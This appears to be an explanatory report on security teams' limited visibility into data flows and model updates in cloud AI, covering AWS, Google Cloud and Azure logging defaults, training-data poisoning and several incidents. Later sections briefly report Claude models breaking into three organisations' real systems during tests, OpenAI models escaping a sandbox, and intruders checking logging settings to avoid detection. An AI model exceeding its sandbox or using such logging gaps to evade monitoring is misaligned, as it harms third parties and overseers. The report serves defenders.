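# Limited Visibility into Data Flows and Model Updates in Cloud AI Development

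## What must a security team be able to see in a cloud AI system?

Cloud AI development means building and running artificial intelligence systems on computers rented from a provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud. A company that does this gives up some knowledge of its own system, because its data passes through storage, training jobs and outside services run by several teams and firms, and the models it depends on change, sometimes without notice from the supplier. Security staff call the amount they can observe "visibility", and theirs is limited for both data flows and model updates. A data flow is any movement or copying of data through the system, from collection to prompts, outputs and logs. A model update is any change that can alter what a deployed model outputs.

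### The parts of the system

A model is a program whose behaviour depends mostly on its weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training software sets the weights by repeatedly running the model on many examples, measuring the error in its answers, and adjusting each weight slightly to reduce it. A language model works on text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

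Companies often adapt an existing model to their own work through fine-tuning or retrieval. Fine-tuning continues the model's training on a smaller, specialised set of examples, which changes its weights. With retrieval, the weights stay the same, and the application searches a store of documents for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt, the text that the model receives. Both methods affect the model's answers, and an intruder can exploit either one. *Exposing hidden threats across the AI development lifecycle in the cloud* (Kestenberg, 2025) points out that someone who tampers with the document store can skew a model's output without touching the model.

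An application reaches a finished model through an endpoint, the network address to which it sends requests. These requests often pass first through a gateway, which is software or a service that forwards a customer's requests to one or more model providers.

Suppose a motor insurer uses two models. One is a classifier that sorts incoming claims into those to pay at once and those to pass to an examiner. The insurer owns this model and retrains it every week on past claims. These claims are stored in a bucket (a named container for files in the cloud), which an automatic job refreshes each night. The other is a language model hosted by an outside company. The insurer's application sends each claim to that model through a gateway and gets back a short summary for the examiner.

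### Who secures which part

Cloud providers divide security work with their customers under a shared responsibility model, and the split depends on what the customer rents. With infrastructure as a service, the customer rents machines, storage and networks and looks after nearly everything that runs on them. Platform as a service adds managed tools and ready-made models. Software as a service is a finished application, and the provider runs almost all of it. For AI, Microsoft distinguishes the platform that runs the model, the application that calls it and the way people use it, and generally makes whoever operates each layer responsible for its security.

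AWS's *AI Security Scoping Matrix* sorts generative AI projects into five scopes, from least to most ownership of the model and its data. The insurer's claim summaries belong in Scope 3, where a company builds its own application on someone else's model. Its classifier comes closest to Scope 5, where a company trains a model from scratch and owns every aspect of it, although AWS wrote the matrix for models that generate content and this one only classifies. If the insurer fine-tuned the language model, the summaries would move to Scope 4. According to AWS's *Providing secure access, usage, and implementation for generative AI model customization*, the insurer would then control its own training data and the customised model, while the model's original maker would keep control of the pre-trained model and its training data.

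The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), divides responsibility more finely. CoSAI wants exactly one accountable party for each component. In the insurer's case, the cloud provider would secure the infrastructure, supply access-control tools and notify customers of incidents. The model provider would test and document its model and publish version and vulnerability disclosures. The insurer's engineers would check inputs, filter outputs and manage user access, and its management would classify the data and set the rules for its use.

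Under CoSAI's scheme, a managed platform's customer has two tasks at the model provider's layer: evaluating the model and choosing the vendor. The insurer can therefore test the summariser from outside or switch suppliers, but the provider holds the information about what changed inside. CoSAI leaves penalties to contracts and regulators, so a model provider's duty to disclose a new version is binding only as far as a contract or law makes it so. CoSAI warns that separate contracts with model makers, cloud platforms and agent frameworks create "operational blind spots" because nobody oversees the whole.

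### One claim and one update

A policyholder reports a damaged car. The record contains a name, a registration number, the car's mileage, a description of the accident and a repair estimate. The application sends the record to the classifier, which refers it to an examiner. The application then sends the text through the gateway to the hosted model for a summary. By the time the examiner sees the summary, copies of the claim may exist in the application's logs, the gateway's logs and the model provider's systems. The route determines which companies hold those copies. Models on Amazon Bedrock, AWS's model-hosting service, run inside AWS's infrastructure, according to AWS's *Security* guide for one of its AI products. A gateway that works with several providers may send this claim to one company and the next claim to another. Once the insurer settles the claim, the nightly job copies the record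 and its outcome into the bucket, and the weekly run trains on them.

The classifier's update starts from that same bucket. A training job reads the files, a script cleans and converts them, and the job writes a new file of weights to a registry, which is a catalogue of model versions. A release step then puts the new file behind the endpoint. Kestenberg describes how an intruder could poison the training files, alter the conversion script, swap the stored model for a malicious one, or deploy a different model to the endpoint. A swap in the registry doesn't change the data or the code, so a team that checked only those would miss it.

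Government guidance is fairly specific about the records that would help. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, advises organisations to log the path that data follows through an AI system and to keep a signed ledger of changes that allows additions but no edits. It also recommends cryptographic hashes, short codes computed from a file that come out different if anyone alters the file. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), ask for version control over hardware, software, settings and training data. They would also track the transformations that a training job makes in memory, which may leave no file behind, and log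 requests, responses and metadata for outside services. For the insurer, that advice comes to roughly this:

| Step | Who | What | Which version | Where to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nightly refresh | Account that ran the job | Claim files added, altered or deleted | Hash of each file | The bucket and any other destination |
| Weekly training | Person or schedule that started the run | Files read, conversions applied | Dataset, code and settings | Model registry |
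| Release of the classifier | Person or process that approved it | New weights file | Hashes of the new file and the one it replaces | Classifier endpoint |
| Sorting a claim | Application account | Claim fields and decision | Classifier version that answered | Claims database |
| Summarising a claim | Application account and gateway key | Prompt, retrieved passages, summary | Model requested and model that answered | Gateway, provider, region, every log that keeps a copy |
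| Update to the hosted model | Model provider | Change to weights, routing, filters or default settings | Old and new version, time of the switch | Endpoints and customers affected |

The insurer can itself record everything about its classifier if it has turned on the relevant logs. It relies partly on the gateway for the summaries, since the gateway may have a record of which provider answered when the application does not. Only the model provider can fill in the last row.

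### Why ordinary monitoring falls short

Operations teams usually monitor a service for errors, delays and unusual load. These measures work well when software crashes or slows down. But if a training run leaves the classifier approving claims it should refer to an examiner, no alarm goes off, because each request still gets a well-formed answer with a success code at normal speed.

With conventional software, an engineer who suspects a recent release can read what changed in the code. The classifier's weekly update may involve no code change, because the same script produces different weights when it runs on new data. Models learn their decision logic from data, as NSA notes, so someone who can manipulate the data can manipulate the logic. Microsoft accurately counts weights among the configurations that change a model's behaviour, but the term could mislead a newcomer because an ordinary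 setting usually has a name and a documented effect. Comparing two weights files shows many small numerical differences, but not which claims will now go through. Megas and colleagues write that it can be difficult or even impossible to predict the effect of a change to a model without making the change and testing the result. The insurer cannot compare weights for the hosted model at all, because it does not have the files.

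The same NIST draft, however, gives the monitoring of outside AI providers its highest priority but concludes that the methods "remain the same" and that AI raises no special considerations there. This seems right for much of the job. Familiar tools can show who called the service, how much data left and whether someone misused a key. But they cannot show whether the model's behavior has changed, for the reason given in the draft's remark about testing. NIST is reviewing comments, according to its *Cyber SI Profile* page, which uses the project's new name, so the passage may still change.

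The insurer could also watch results, such as the share of claims that the classifier pays automatically. This would reveal a large shift, but probably not a small one that favoured invoices from a single garage, and investigators may need months to establish that a paid claim was fraudulent. Summaries are even harder to judge because a language model usually picks its tokens partly by chance. It can word the same claim differently each time, so one odd summary proves very little.

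### The claim and the evidence for it

People in the security industry have made the general claim for some years. Sunday and Shahrivar (2024) wrote in *Securing AI Development in the Cloud*, a blog post for the security company Rapid7, that "limited visibility into complex data flows and model updates" can give security teams blind spots and stop them from monitoring properly for threats or anomalies. They cite no incident or measurement to support this. The next paragraph of the post cites a survey by HiddenLayer, another security vendor, in which 77% of companies had identified breaches of their AI in the previous year. That figure cannot support the point about blind spots, because it covers only breaches that companies detected.

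Rapid7's post goes on to promote its own product, InsightCloudSec, which offers "real-time visibility" into AI resources across the large clouds. Kestenberg's account of the stages of development also ends by presenting a Microsoft product, Defender for Cloud. In *Securing AI's new frontier*, a Help Net Security interview, the chief executive of the vendor Noma Security said that application security teams have no visibility into the work of data and machine-learning teams. Agreement among sellers that visibility is lacking is weak evidence, though they may still be right. As Sunday and Shahrivar describe it, InsightCloudSec finds misconfigured resources, shows who can reach them and collects users' actions. That could help the insurer notice a publicly accessible storage bucket, but they describe no feature that would detect a change to the hosted summariser.

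The claim is only that poor visibility *can* create blind spots, so a single example would make it true. It is harder to establish how often missing records let attacks or faults go unnoticed, and how much harm follows. Investigations of incidents would support a stronger claim if they showed that a particular missing record would have exposed the problem. So would surveys of how many organisations keep such records, or trials in which teams with standard tools missed a planted change that better-equipped teams caught. That claim would be weaker if most victims had the evidence in their logs but didn't look at it, or if customers could easily detect changes in a hosted model from outside. Better record-keeping would then matter less than reviewing existing logs or routine testing.

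### Attack, fault or undisclosed change

The phrase "threats or anomalies" groups events with different causes and remedies. In an attack, someone deliberately alters the system or takes data from it without authority. An intruder who gains write access to the insurer's bucket might relabel fraudulent claims as genuine, so that the next training run teaches the classifier to approve such claims. The insurer would have to shut the intruder out, preserve evidence and work out which model versions were trained on the altered files.

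NSA's example of an accidental fault is a data pipeline in which a unit changes from miles to kilometres. If that happened to the mileage field, the classifier would treat every car as much more heavily used than it is, and the insurer would need to correct the data and retrain.

In a deliberate undisclosed change, the provider alters the hosted model for its own reasons, perhaps to cut costs, and does not tell customers. If the version label also stays the same, this is a silent change. No one has broken in and, from the provider's side, nothing has gone wrong, so the insurer must rely on its contract or change supplier. The update may still affect security, for example by loosening a filter that the insurer used to keep personal details out of summaries.

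NSA offers a rule of thumb for telling attacks from drift, the gradual divergence of incoming data from the data a model learned on. Slow decline more likely means drift, while abrupt, dramatic change more likely means that someone is trying to compromise the model. This rule fits cloud AI poorly. A switch from miles to kilometres takes effect all at once, yet NSA lists it as a cause of drift, and a provider's update can be just as abrupt. An attacker also has good reason to go slowly, and Kestenberg describes poisoned data that alters a model's behaviour only subtly.

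Records distinguish the cases better than the speed of the change does. If the classifier starts to misjudge claims, the hashes show which files changed, and the access log shows whether the usual job or an unfamiliar account wrote them. A write by the usual job doesn't rule out an intruder, who may have stolen the job's credentials. The insurer has much less evidence about the hosted summariser. An intruder at the provider, a bug in the provider's software and a release that the provider chose not to mention could all appear in the insurer's logs as a run of successful requests.

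## Which data movements go unrecorded?

An investigator who suspected tampering with the insurer's claim files would first ask which accounts had written to the bucket. The insurer may not know, because cloud providers generally turn on only the management log by default. This log records actions on cloud resources, such as creating a bucket, changing who may open it or setting up an endpoint. A separate data-access log records what happens to the contents, including each file that someone reads, writes or deletes and, in many services, each call to a model.

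If an intruder used a stolen password to download 40,000 claims from the bucket, the management log would not record the download, because the bucket's name, permissions and files would stay the same. If the intruder made the bucket public first, the log would show that change but not who downloaded the files afterwards.

### What the large clouds record by default

| | AWS | Google Cloud | Microsoft Azure |
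|---|---|---|---|
| Management actions | On | On, and customers cannot turn it off | On |
| Reads and writes of stored files | Off until the customer enables CloudTrail data events | Off, with some exceptions, until the customer enables Data Access audit logs | Off until the customer creates a diagnostic setting |
| Training jobs | Creation of the job on, file reads off | Configuration changes on, file reads off | Management actions on, file reads off |
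| Calls to hosted models | On at one Bedrock address, off at the other | Off until the customer enables Data Access audit logs | Off until the customer creates a diagnostic setting |
| Prompt and response text | Off; Bedrock invocation logging captures it at one address only | Off; request-response logging captures it | Missing from Azure OpenAI's own logs; a gateway can capture it |

AWS keeps both kinds of log in a service called CloudTrail, which labels the entries "management events" and "data events". According to AWS's *Logging data events*, CloudTrail does not log data events by default, and they cost extra. However, AWS's customer security guidance *WKLD.07* recommends logging them for any bucket that holds sensitive or business-critical data, and the insurer's claims are both.

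AWS keeps management events in a free, searchable history for 90 days, according to the guide to SageMaker, its service for training and running models. This history doesn't include data events. Ninety days could easily be too short for a slow fraud investigation, and a customer who wants to keep management events longer must set up a "trail", a standing instruction to copy events to a storage bucket.

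The default log records the creation of a training job, an endpoint or a notebook, according to AWS's *Logging and monitoring*. For a training job, it also shows who started it. The log includes the job's reads of files from the bucket and calls to the finished classifier's endpoint only if data events are switched on. Even then, AWS omits the parameters of ordinary endpoint calls, so the insurer's own application would have to record which claim went in and which decision came out.

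How CloudTrail logs calls to hosted models on Amazon Bedrock depends on which of two addresses the application uses, bedrock-runtime or bedrock-mantle. At bedrock-runtime, the usual calls count as management events, so CloudTrail logs them at no charge. The sample entry in AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail* gives the caller, time, network address and model, but no prompt. At bedrock-mantle, the same kind of call is a data event, and AWS's *Monitor bedrock-mantle API calls using CloudTrail* warns that customers who need an audit trail must enable data event logging themselves. Two of the insurer's applications could therefore call the same model and leave different records because one line of their code differs. AWS's *Endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock* recommends bedrock-runtime for new applications, and it is also the better choice for logging.

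Recording the text of prompts and responses requires a separate feature, described in AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*. Once a customer enables it in a region, Bedrock saves the full request and response with the caller's identity. The feature covers only the bedrock-runtime address, so a team that moved its application to bedrock-mantle would lose its prompt log while the application kept working normally.

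Google's management log, Admin Activity, is always on. Its data-access log is off by default except for some services of BigQuery, Google's database for large-scale analysis, according to Google Cloud's *Enable Data Access audit logs*. An administrator can enable the log for a whole organisation, and individual projects cannot then disable it. But administrators can exempt named accounts. If someone at the insurer exempted the account that runs the nightly job, perhaps because it produced most of the entries, an intruder who stole that account's credentials could read every claim without leaving a data-access entry.

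Google splits its records of model calls between two logs. According to Google Cloud's guide for its AI platform, the data-access log records the caller, the network address and the model, but not the text. Request-response logging, a separate feature, saves the text but not the caller's identity or address. An investigator who wants to know who sent a particular prompt has to match entries from both logs.

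Logs can also fail to show who sent a request. When an application uses a standard Google API key (a password for software), the log lists every request under the single service account behind the key, whichever employee or program sent it. Requests made in Google's "express mode" produce no data-access log that the customer can read.

Azure automatically stores its management log, called the activity log. Microsoft's *Monitor Azure OpenAI* states that Azure does not store resource logs, which cover what happens inside a service, until the customer creates a "diagnostic setting" specifying where to send them. The customer has to do this separately for each AI resource, according to Microsoft's instructions for Foundry, its platform for hosted models. Logging of reads, writes and deletions in file storage is also disabled by default, according to Tenable's *4.13 Ensure Storage logging is Enabled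 for Blob Service*, a check from a Center for Internet Security benchmark.

Sources disagree about whether Azure's resource logs contain prompts. A reply to the Microsoft Q&A forum question *How do I see the logs of my model calls on Azure OpenAI?* says that two fields in Foundry's RequestResponse log category hold the prompt and the answer. Microsoft's guide *Implement advanced monitoring for Azure OpenAI through a gateway* states that Azure OpenAI does not log inputs and outputs, and *Microsoft Foundry Integration*, documentation from Elastic, which sells log-analysis software, says the same about Foundry's default logging. Microsoft's guide is stronger evidence than the forum reply, but the insurer could check for itself by sending a prompt that contains a made-up word and then searching the log for that word.

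An Azure customer can capture the text of prompts and responses by routing calls through API Management, Microsoft's gateway product, and turning on message logging. Microsoft's *Log token usage, prompts, and completions for LLM APIs* lists a limit of 2 MB per request or response. More recently, Microsoft announced that Purview, its data-compliance product, could store prompts and responses from Foundry applications, with worldwide release starting in mid-May 2026.

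Even with these defaults, a security team can detect some suspicious activity. GuardDuty, an AWS threat-detection service, analyses CloudTrail entries once a customer enables it. According to AWS, it can flag a user who logs in from a new location and then removes Bedrock's content filters or changes the bucket that supplies training data. These examples involve changes to settings, which someone quietly downloading data through a legitimate account would not need to make.

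### Copies that escape the record

Even if the insurer switched on every log in the table, some copies of a claim would go unrecorded, because these logs cover only requests to the cloud's services. Once a file is on a rented machine, a program there can copy it again without making such a request.

Unrecorded data movements are common in notebooks. A notebook is an interactive page where an analyst writes code and sees the results, and in cloud AI work it usually runs on a rented machine. Data events would show that the notebook's account read 5,000 claims from the bucket, but not that the analyst then saved an extract to the machine's disk or pasted twenty rows into an email.

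Training jobs make similar copies. A job typically loads the claim files onto its machine, converts them and may write intermediate versions to disk. These copies usually disappear when the machine shuts down, unless someone has saved a snapshot (a stored copy of the whole disk). AWS lets users read a snapshot block by block without attaching it to a machine. It also classes those reads as data events, so the default log would not record them.

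The document store behind the summariser holds another set of copies. If the insurer used a Bedrock knowledge base, AWS's ready-made retrieval service, AWS would class each search as a data event, which default settings don't record. With those settings, the insurer could see that its application called the model at bedrock-runtime, but not that a search had just retrieved another customer's claim. The prompt log would show the retrieved passages if the application pasted them into a prompt sent to bedrock-runtime.

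Evaluation sets are often kept after the work they were made for has ended. To compare two versions of a model, staff set aside real claims with known outcomes and run both versions on them. When the test runs as a Bedrock evaluation job, its reads from and writes to the bucket are again data events, according to AWS's *CloudTrail management events in model evaluation jobs*. This leaves a second bucket with real names and registration numbers, which people may think of as test material.

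Gateways and caches create a different gap, because the model's log may not show what a user received or who the user was. A gateway can answer from a cache of recent responses without calling the model, and Microsoft points out that the model's log will then contain neither the question nor the answer. Even when the gateway does call the model, the log may identify only the gateway's own account. Azure OpenAI's logs also mask the last part of the caller's network address. The gateway is the best place to record all this, because it receives the original request and returns the final response. If an outside company runs the gateway, though, that company holds the fullest record of the insurer's prompts.

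Bedrock can also send a claim to a different region for processing than the insurer expects. For streamed answers, AWS adds a second log entry that shows the region where the model ran. An insurer that has promised to keep data in one country should check this second entry, because the main entry shows only the region where AWS recorded the call.

Staff who use AI tools without approval, a practice often called shadow AI, bypass all of these logs. If an examiner pastes a claim into a chatbot through a personal account, the request goes from the examiner's browser to the chatbot company without passing through the insurer's cloud account. Web traffic records might show a visit to the chatbot's site, but they would rarely show what the examiner pasted, because websites normally encrypt their traffic.

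### What the model's supplier keeps

Further copies may remain with the cloud provider or the company that made the model. Bedrock controls this through a setting called the data retention mode. In the mode named "none", AWS writes no prompts or responses to durable storage and shares none with the model's maker, according to AWS's *Data retention*. Other modes allow more storage or sharing. Bedrock's Responses API stores data by default. A developer can switch this off for a single request, but AWS warns that data sent to some models may still be kept for safety review and that the customer cannot then retrieve it. The insurer could not inspect such a copy.

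Bedrock's terms for sharing and retaining data differ by model. OpenAI says that AWS does not share prompts with it under Bedrock's default mode, but that for certain GPT models AWS keeps traffic flagged by an automatic classifier for up to 30 days. Customers can use some other models only if they let AWS share data with the models' developers. AWS says that retention for Anthropic's models changed starting with Claude Fable 5 and that earlier Claude models are unaffected.

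The analyst firm Securosis objected to how AWS introduced this change. It argued that anyone with a suitable key could alter the setting for a whole account with one call, before the security team had heard of the feature, and that Anthropic would then hold the prompts and outputs of the models concerned for 30 days. AWS replies in effect that customers always control their retention policy, since Bedrock refuses a request when a model requires more retention than the customer has allowed. Both can be true, because at the insurer the customer exercising that control might be one developer who wanted to try a new model. It would be sensible to restrict who can change the setting.

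For certain advanced models, Google Cloud similarly shares prompts and responses with the model's maker in real time so that the maker can look for abuse. The customer must first accept an addendum to its contract and enable the sharing. Administrators can block sharing by limiting one permission or by placing the project inside a network boundary that prevents such transfers by default.

A model bought through Azure may not run on Microsoft's infrastructure. A reply on Microsoft Q&A says that Anthropic processes prompts to its Claude models in Foundry on its own infrastructure, while Microsoft handles identity, billing and access. The insurer should confirm this in its contract terms, because a forum reply isn't binding. Even so, the insurer can't tell which company receives the claims just from knowing that it bought the model through Azure.

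### Why teams leave the logs off

Providers and auditors mostly give log volume as the reason data movements go unrecorded. Cloudaware, which sells cloud-management software, says that Google's data-access logs are off by default because they can be quite large. AWS's *Enabling CloudTrail event logging for S3 buckets and objects* warns that a busy bucket can generate thousands of entries in a short time. Tenable's *3.13 Ensure Storage logging is Enabled for Blob Service* tells Azure customers not to enable file logging until they know whether they need it, because of the possible storage cost.

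Training could account for most of the insurer's data events. Suppose the insurer receives 10,000 claims a day, stores each as a separate file and trains the classifier every week on the last three years of claims. Each training run then reads about 11 million files (10,000 × 365 × 3). At one request per file, that is roughly 570 million data events a year, while the nightly job adds only 3.65 million writes. If the nightly job instead packed each day's claims into one file, a training run would read 1,095 files, and training would generate about 57,000 events a year. However, the log would then show which day's file an intruder opened but not which claims the intruder wanted.

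The insurer could also use CloudTrail's filters to cut the volume. If it logged only writes and deletions, it would remove more than 99% of the events in the original arrangement. It would still catch someone who altered the training data, but it would miss a thief who only read the files. Alternatively, it could log every account except the training job's. This would record unusual readers at low volume, but it would fail in the same way as Google's exemptions if an intruder stole the excluded account's credentials. The second filter seems better for most companies, provided they guard that account closely.

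Prompt logs are small if they contain only text. If a prompt, its retrieved passages and the summary come to 15 KB, 10,000 claims a day produce 150 MB of logs, or about 55 GB a year. Adding ten 3 MB photographs to each claim would bring the log to 300 GB a day, about 2,000 times as much. AWS lets customers choose whether to log text, images or both, so the insurer could log the text without the photographs.

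The stronger argument against prompt logs is privacy. A year of logs would hold 3.65 million prompts with names, registration numbers and accounts of accidents, creating what amounts to a second claims database, probably managed by different people. Microsoft tells customers to keep treating sensitive data as sensitive after monitoring has captured it. On AWS, the prompt log may itself be stored in a bucket, and the insurer will have no record of who reads the log unless it also enables data events for that bucket.

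Providers have built some of this caution into their products. AWS replaces the prompts in certain SageMaker training records with a notice that it has hidden them for security reasons. Google Cloud requires a special role to read data-access logs, and its general Editor role is not enough.

Google also lets customers log the text of only a sample of requests. Google Cloud presents this as a way to reduce storage costs. Sampling also limits the privacy risk, but it weakens the log as evidence. If the insurer logged 10% of requests at random, a single suspicious prompt would have a one in ten chance of appearing. For *n* suspicious prompts, the chance that at least one appears is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which passes 90% at 22 prompts. The insurer could therefore detect a sustained leak from the sample, but could not determine which customers to notify, because about nine in ten of the affected prompts would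 be missing.

A reasonable compromise is to record the caller, time, model and size of every request, and to keep the full text for a short period under tighter access controls than those on the claims database. Storage would cost the insurer little. The main expense would be staff time to set the rules, check each region and resource, and delete the text on schedule.

### How common the gaps are

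A default setting applies only to customers who have never changed it, and the providers' guides do not give the number of such customers. The benchmark check for Azure file logging suggests that auditors consider the setting worth looking for, but it does not measure how many customers keep the default.

Questionnaires would be a poor way to find out which data movements go unrecorded. A manager might truthfully answer that the company logs its model calls without knowing that a colleague had exempted an account or moved an application to bedrock-mantle. Scans of the actual settings in many companies' cloud accounts would be far more convincing, particularly if the company selling the scanner did not choose the sample. The use of unapproved chatbots is even harder to measure because employees have a reason not to admit breaking a rule. Network records from a range of companies would give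 a better estimate than asking employees, although they would miss anyone who used a personal phone.

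## What attacks have used these gaps?

Missing logs can help an intruder only after they have found a way in. In the incidents below, the way in was a stolen credential, a link that shared too much, a tampered software package, a test environment with internet access or a flaw in a supplier's product. Better records would mainly have helped someone notice sooner. The harm from an incident is roughly *F* + *rT*, where *F* is the immediate harm from entry, *r* is the further harm per day and *T* is the number of days until someone stops it. Tight permissions and prompt repairs can prevent an incident or reduce *F* and *r*. Visibility reduces *T*, so it matters most when the harm keeps growing.

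| Incident | Way in | What it exposed | How long | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft research data, 2020–2023 | Storage link that shared too much | 38 terabytes, including passwords and internal messages | About three years | Outside researchers |
| Stolen model access, 2024 | Known flaw in a website toolkit | Use of hosted models at the owner's expense | As long as the credentials worked | Outside researchers |
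| LiteLLM gateway, March 2026 | Tampered release of a software package | Cloud credentials and server keys | 40 minutes to three hours, longer for stolen keys | Engineers whose machines crashed |
| Anthropic's security tests, disclosed July 2026 | Internet access during tests | Systems of three other organisations | Until Anthropic reviewed its transcripts | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's business software, October 2026 | Flaws in other companies' products | Salaries, meeting transcripts, internal messages, contact details | Under 12 hours to find a route; Anthropic says it cut off access the same day | Anthropic's monitoring, in part |

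### A storage link at Microsoft

Microsoft's AI researchers posted a link on GitHub, a code-sharing site, so that others could download material for training image-recognition models. The link contained a shared access signature (SAS) token, an Azure feature that builds permission into a web address so that anyone with the link can open the files. The creator of such a link can limit it to specific files, but this one also opened 38 terabytes of private data, according to *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*, a report by Wiz, the cloud security company that found the exposure. The private data included backups of two employees' workstations, with passwords, private keys and more than 30,000 internal Teams messages.

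ITPro's *Microsoft mishap leaves 38TB of private data exposed for three years* dates the mistake to 2020. Wiz found the link to the data on 22 June 2023 and alerted Microsoft, according to Fortune (2023).

Microsoft's security staff had no easy way to see which links were live. Vumetric's *Microsoft leaks 38TB of private data via unsecured Azure storage* (2023) quotes Wiz's explanation that SAS tokens are "very hard to track" because the Azure portal has no central place to manage them. With a list of active links, showing what each one opened and when it expired, staff would probably have found at the first review the link that exposed the data. Azure's data-access log, which is off by default, would have been less useful. The researchers wanted strangers to download from this account, so most reads from unknown addresses would have been legitimate, and only reads of the backup files would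 have looked suspicious.

The exposure happened because a link gave access to more files than it should have. Limiting the link to the right files would have prevented the exposure however poor the records were, but poor visibility probably let it last for three years and may also have limited what Microsoft could learn afterwards. The Record's *Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of data from employee workstations* reports that, according to a Microsoft spokesperson, the company had confirmed that the leak exposed no customer data and put no other internal services at risk. Microsoft could check for customer data by listing the files, but to rule out that a stranger had copied the passwords, it would have needed records of reads going back to 2020.

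### Stolen credentials and other people's bills

*LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024) describes intruders who stole cloud credentials from a system running a vulnerable version of Laravel, a toolkit for building websites, and used them to target ten hosted model services. Sysdig, the cloud security company that published the post, believes the intruders meant to sell access to other criminals while the account's owner paid the bill.

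The intruders at first did just enough to learn what the credentials allowed and what usage limits applied. According to the copy of the post in CTFIOT's *LLMjacking*, they also checked the account's logging settings where they could, so that they could avoid detection when they ran prompts. This doesn't mean that intruders leave when they find logging switched on.

CyberInsider reported Sysdig's later findings that the practice had grown, with a tenfold rise in model requests by July 2024 and costs of more than $100,000 a day. Attackers mostly used Amazon Bedrock, and most of their prompts were for role-playing conversations. At $100,000 a day, an owner who noticed after a month would owe about $3 million. Noticing after a day would avoid 97% of that. Here *F* is close to zero and almost all of the harm comes from delay.

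The default logs would have been enough to catch some of this. If someone stole the motor insurer's credentials and used them at Bedrock's bedrock-runtime address, the insurer's staff could check those logs and see calls from an unfamiliar network address. A prompt log would make the theft more obvious, because a role-playing conversation looks nothing like a claim summary. On Google Cloud and Azure, a customer who kept the default settings might learn of the theft only from the bill.

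A spending alert would catch heavy use on any of these clouds. It would probably miss a thief who added fifty dollars a day to the bill of an account that normally spent thousands, and the missing call log would matter much more in that case. But in every version of this attack, the owner could have kept the intruder out by repairing the web server, or limited the damage by not giving the server's credentials permission to call models.

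### A tampered gateway package

LiteLLM is a widely used gateway package that lets an application reach hundreds of language models. On 24 March 2026, two tampered versions appeared on PyPI, the public catalogue from which Python programmers install software. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) names Trivy, a security scanner that ran in the project's automated build process, as the suspected source. According to the security vendor Trend Micro, the malicious code stole cloud credentials and server keys. Gateways are attractive targets because they often hold keys for several model providers.

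Engineers discovered the LiteLLM attack by accident. Trend Micro says that a bug made the malware start endless copies of itself until the machine crashed, and that nobody would have noticed if the attackers had written better code. That may overstate the case, because someone could have found the file by inspecting the package, although it was the crashes that prompted people to look. *My minute-by-minute response to the LiteLLM malware attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts how Callum McMahon, who reported the malware to PyPI, inspected a fresh copy in an isolated environment with help from Anthropic's Claude.

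Accounts differ on how long the packages were available. LiteLLM says PyPI quarantined them after about 40 minutes. NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise*, an alert for Britain's health service, gives an upload time of 10:39 UTC and a quarantine time of 13:38, almost three hours later. A company checking whether it installed a bad version should use the longer period. Removing the package doesn't cancel the stolen keys, which work until their owner replaces them.

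Customers who ran LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made bundle of the gateway and the software it needs, were protected without any extra visibility because the image specified exact versions of its components and did not fetch the new packages from PyPI. For everyone else, an inventory of which machine installed which version, and when, would have been useful. A company with this inventory could have found its affected machines in minutes, instead of having to search each machine or replace every key that might have been exposed.

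Logs of outgoing traffic might have shown credentials leaving for an unfamiliar address, but the theft could have been over before anyone read them. So *F* was large in this case, and better visibility would mostly have helped with the clean-up. At that stage, data-access logs could also have shown whether anyone had used a stolen key to read files. LiteLLM checked its last 20 versions by hand in case earlier releases had also been tampered with. It found no sign of tampering and had a security company, Veria Labs, review the result.

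### Break-ins recorded in Anthropic's transcripts

Sometimes the record exists but nobody has read it closely enough. Anthropic tests how well its Claude models can break into computer systems. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a Claude model reached the internet during these tests and gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic disclosed this on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment.

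Anthropic found the three incidents by reviewing transcripts of its tests, so more logging on its side would have added little. An automatic alert whenever a model contacted an outside address could have exposed the problem during the test, and a test environment without internet access would have prevented it. Kok Tin Gan, who runs the cybersecurity firm NyxLab, told Fortune (2026) that the issue is increasingly what authority an AI system has and "which actions require approval". This explains these incidents better than a lack of records does.

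### Outside software at Anthropic

In October 2026 the startup Cathedral announced that its AI agents had found routes into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. Cathedral, founded by former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency, was testing under an Anthropic programme that lets outsiders look for security flaws. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) explains that the agents went through third-party software for administration, sales, human resources and IT. According to Cathedral's draft report, the agents reached meeting transcripts, salary and job-offer details, and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

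Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had entered a limited set of systems. These held business contact details for customers and partners and some basic user account records, according to Yildirim (2026) in *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic*. Anthropic says that Cathedral did not reach source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude, and that the researchers had first spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software. The 12 hours therefore cover only the successful part of the search, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Des agents IA accèdent à des données internes d'Anthropic*.

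The two companies also disagree about what the test means, and 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a report in Chinese, gives both positions. Cathedral calls the result a wake-up call for American companies. Anthropic replies that Cathedral exaggerated the implications for national security, broke some of the programme's rules and did not report everything it had done. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to an absolute minimum. Neither company is neutral, since Cathedral sells security tools and Anthropic has a reputation to protect.

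Alex Stamos, chief information security officer of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the draft at the *Washington Post*'s invitation and took a middle position. He thought that the researchers had found a significant problem and that, although every company struggles with outside applications that connect to its systems, Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

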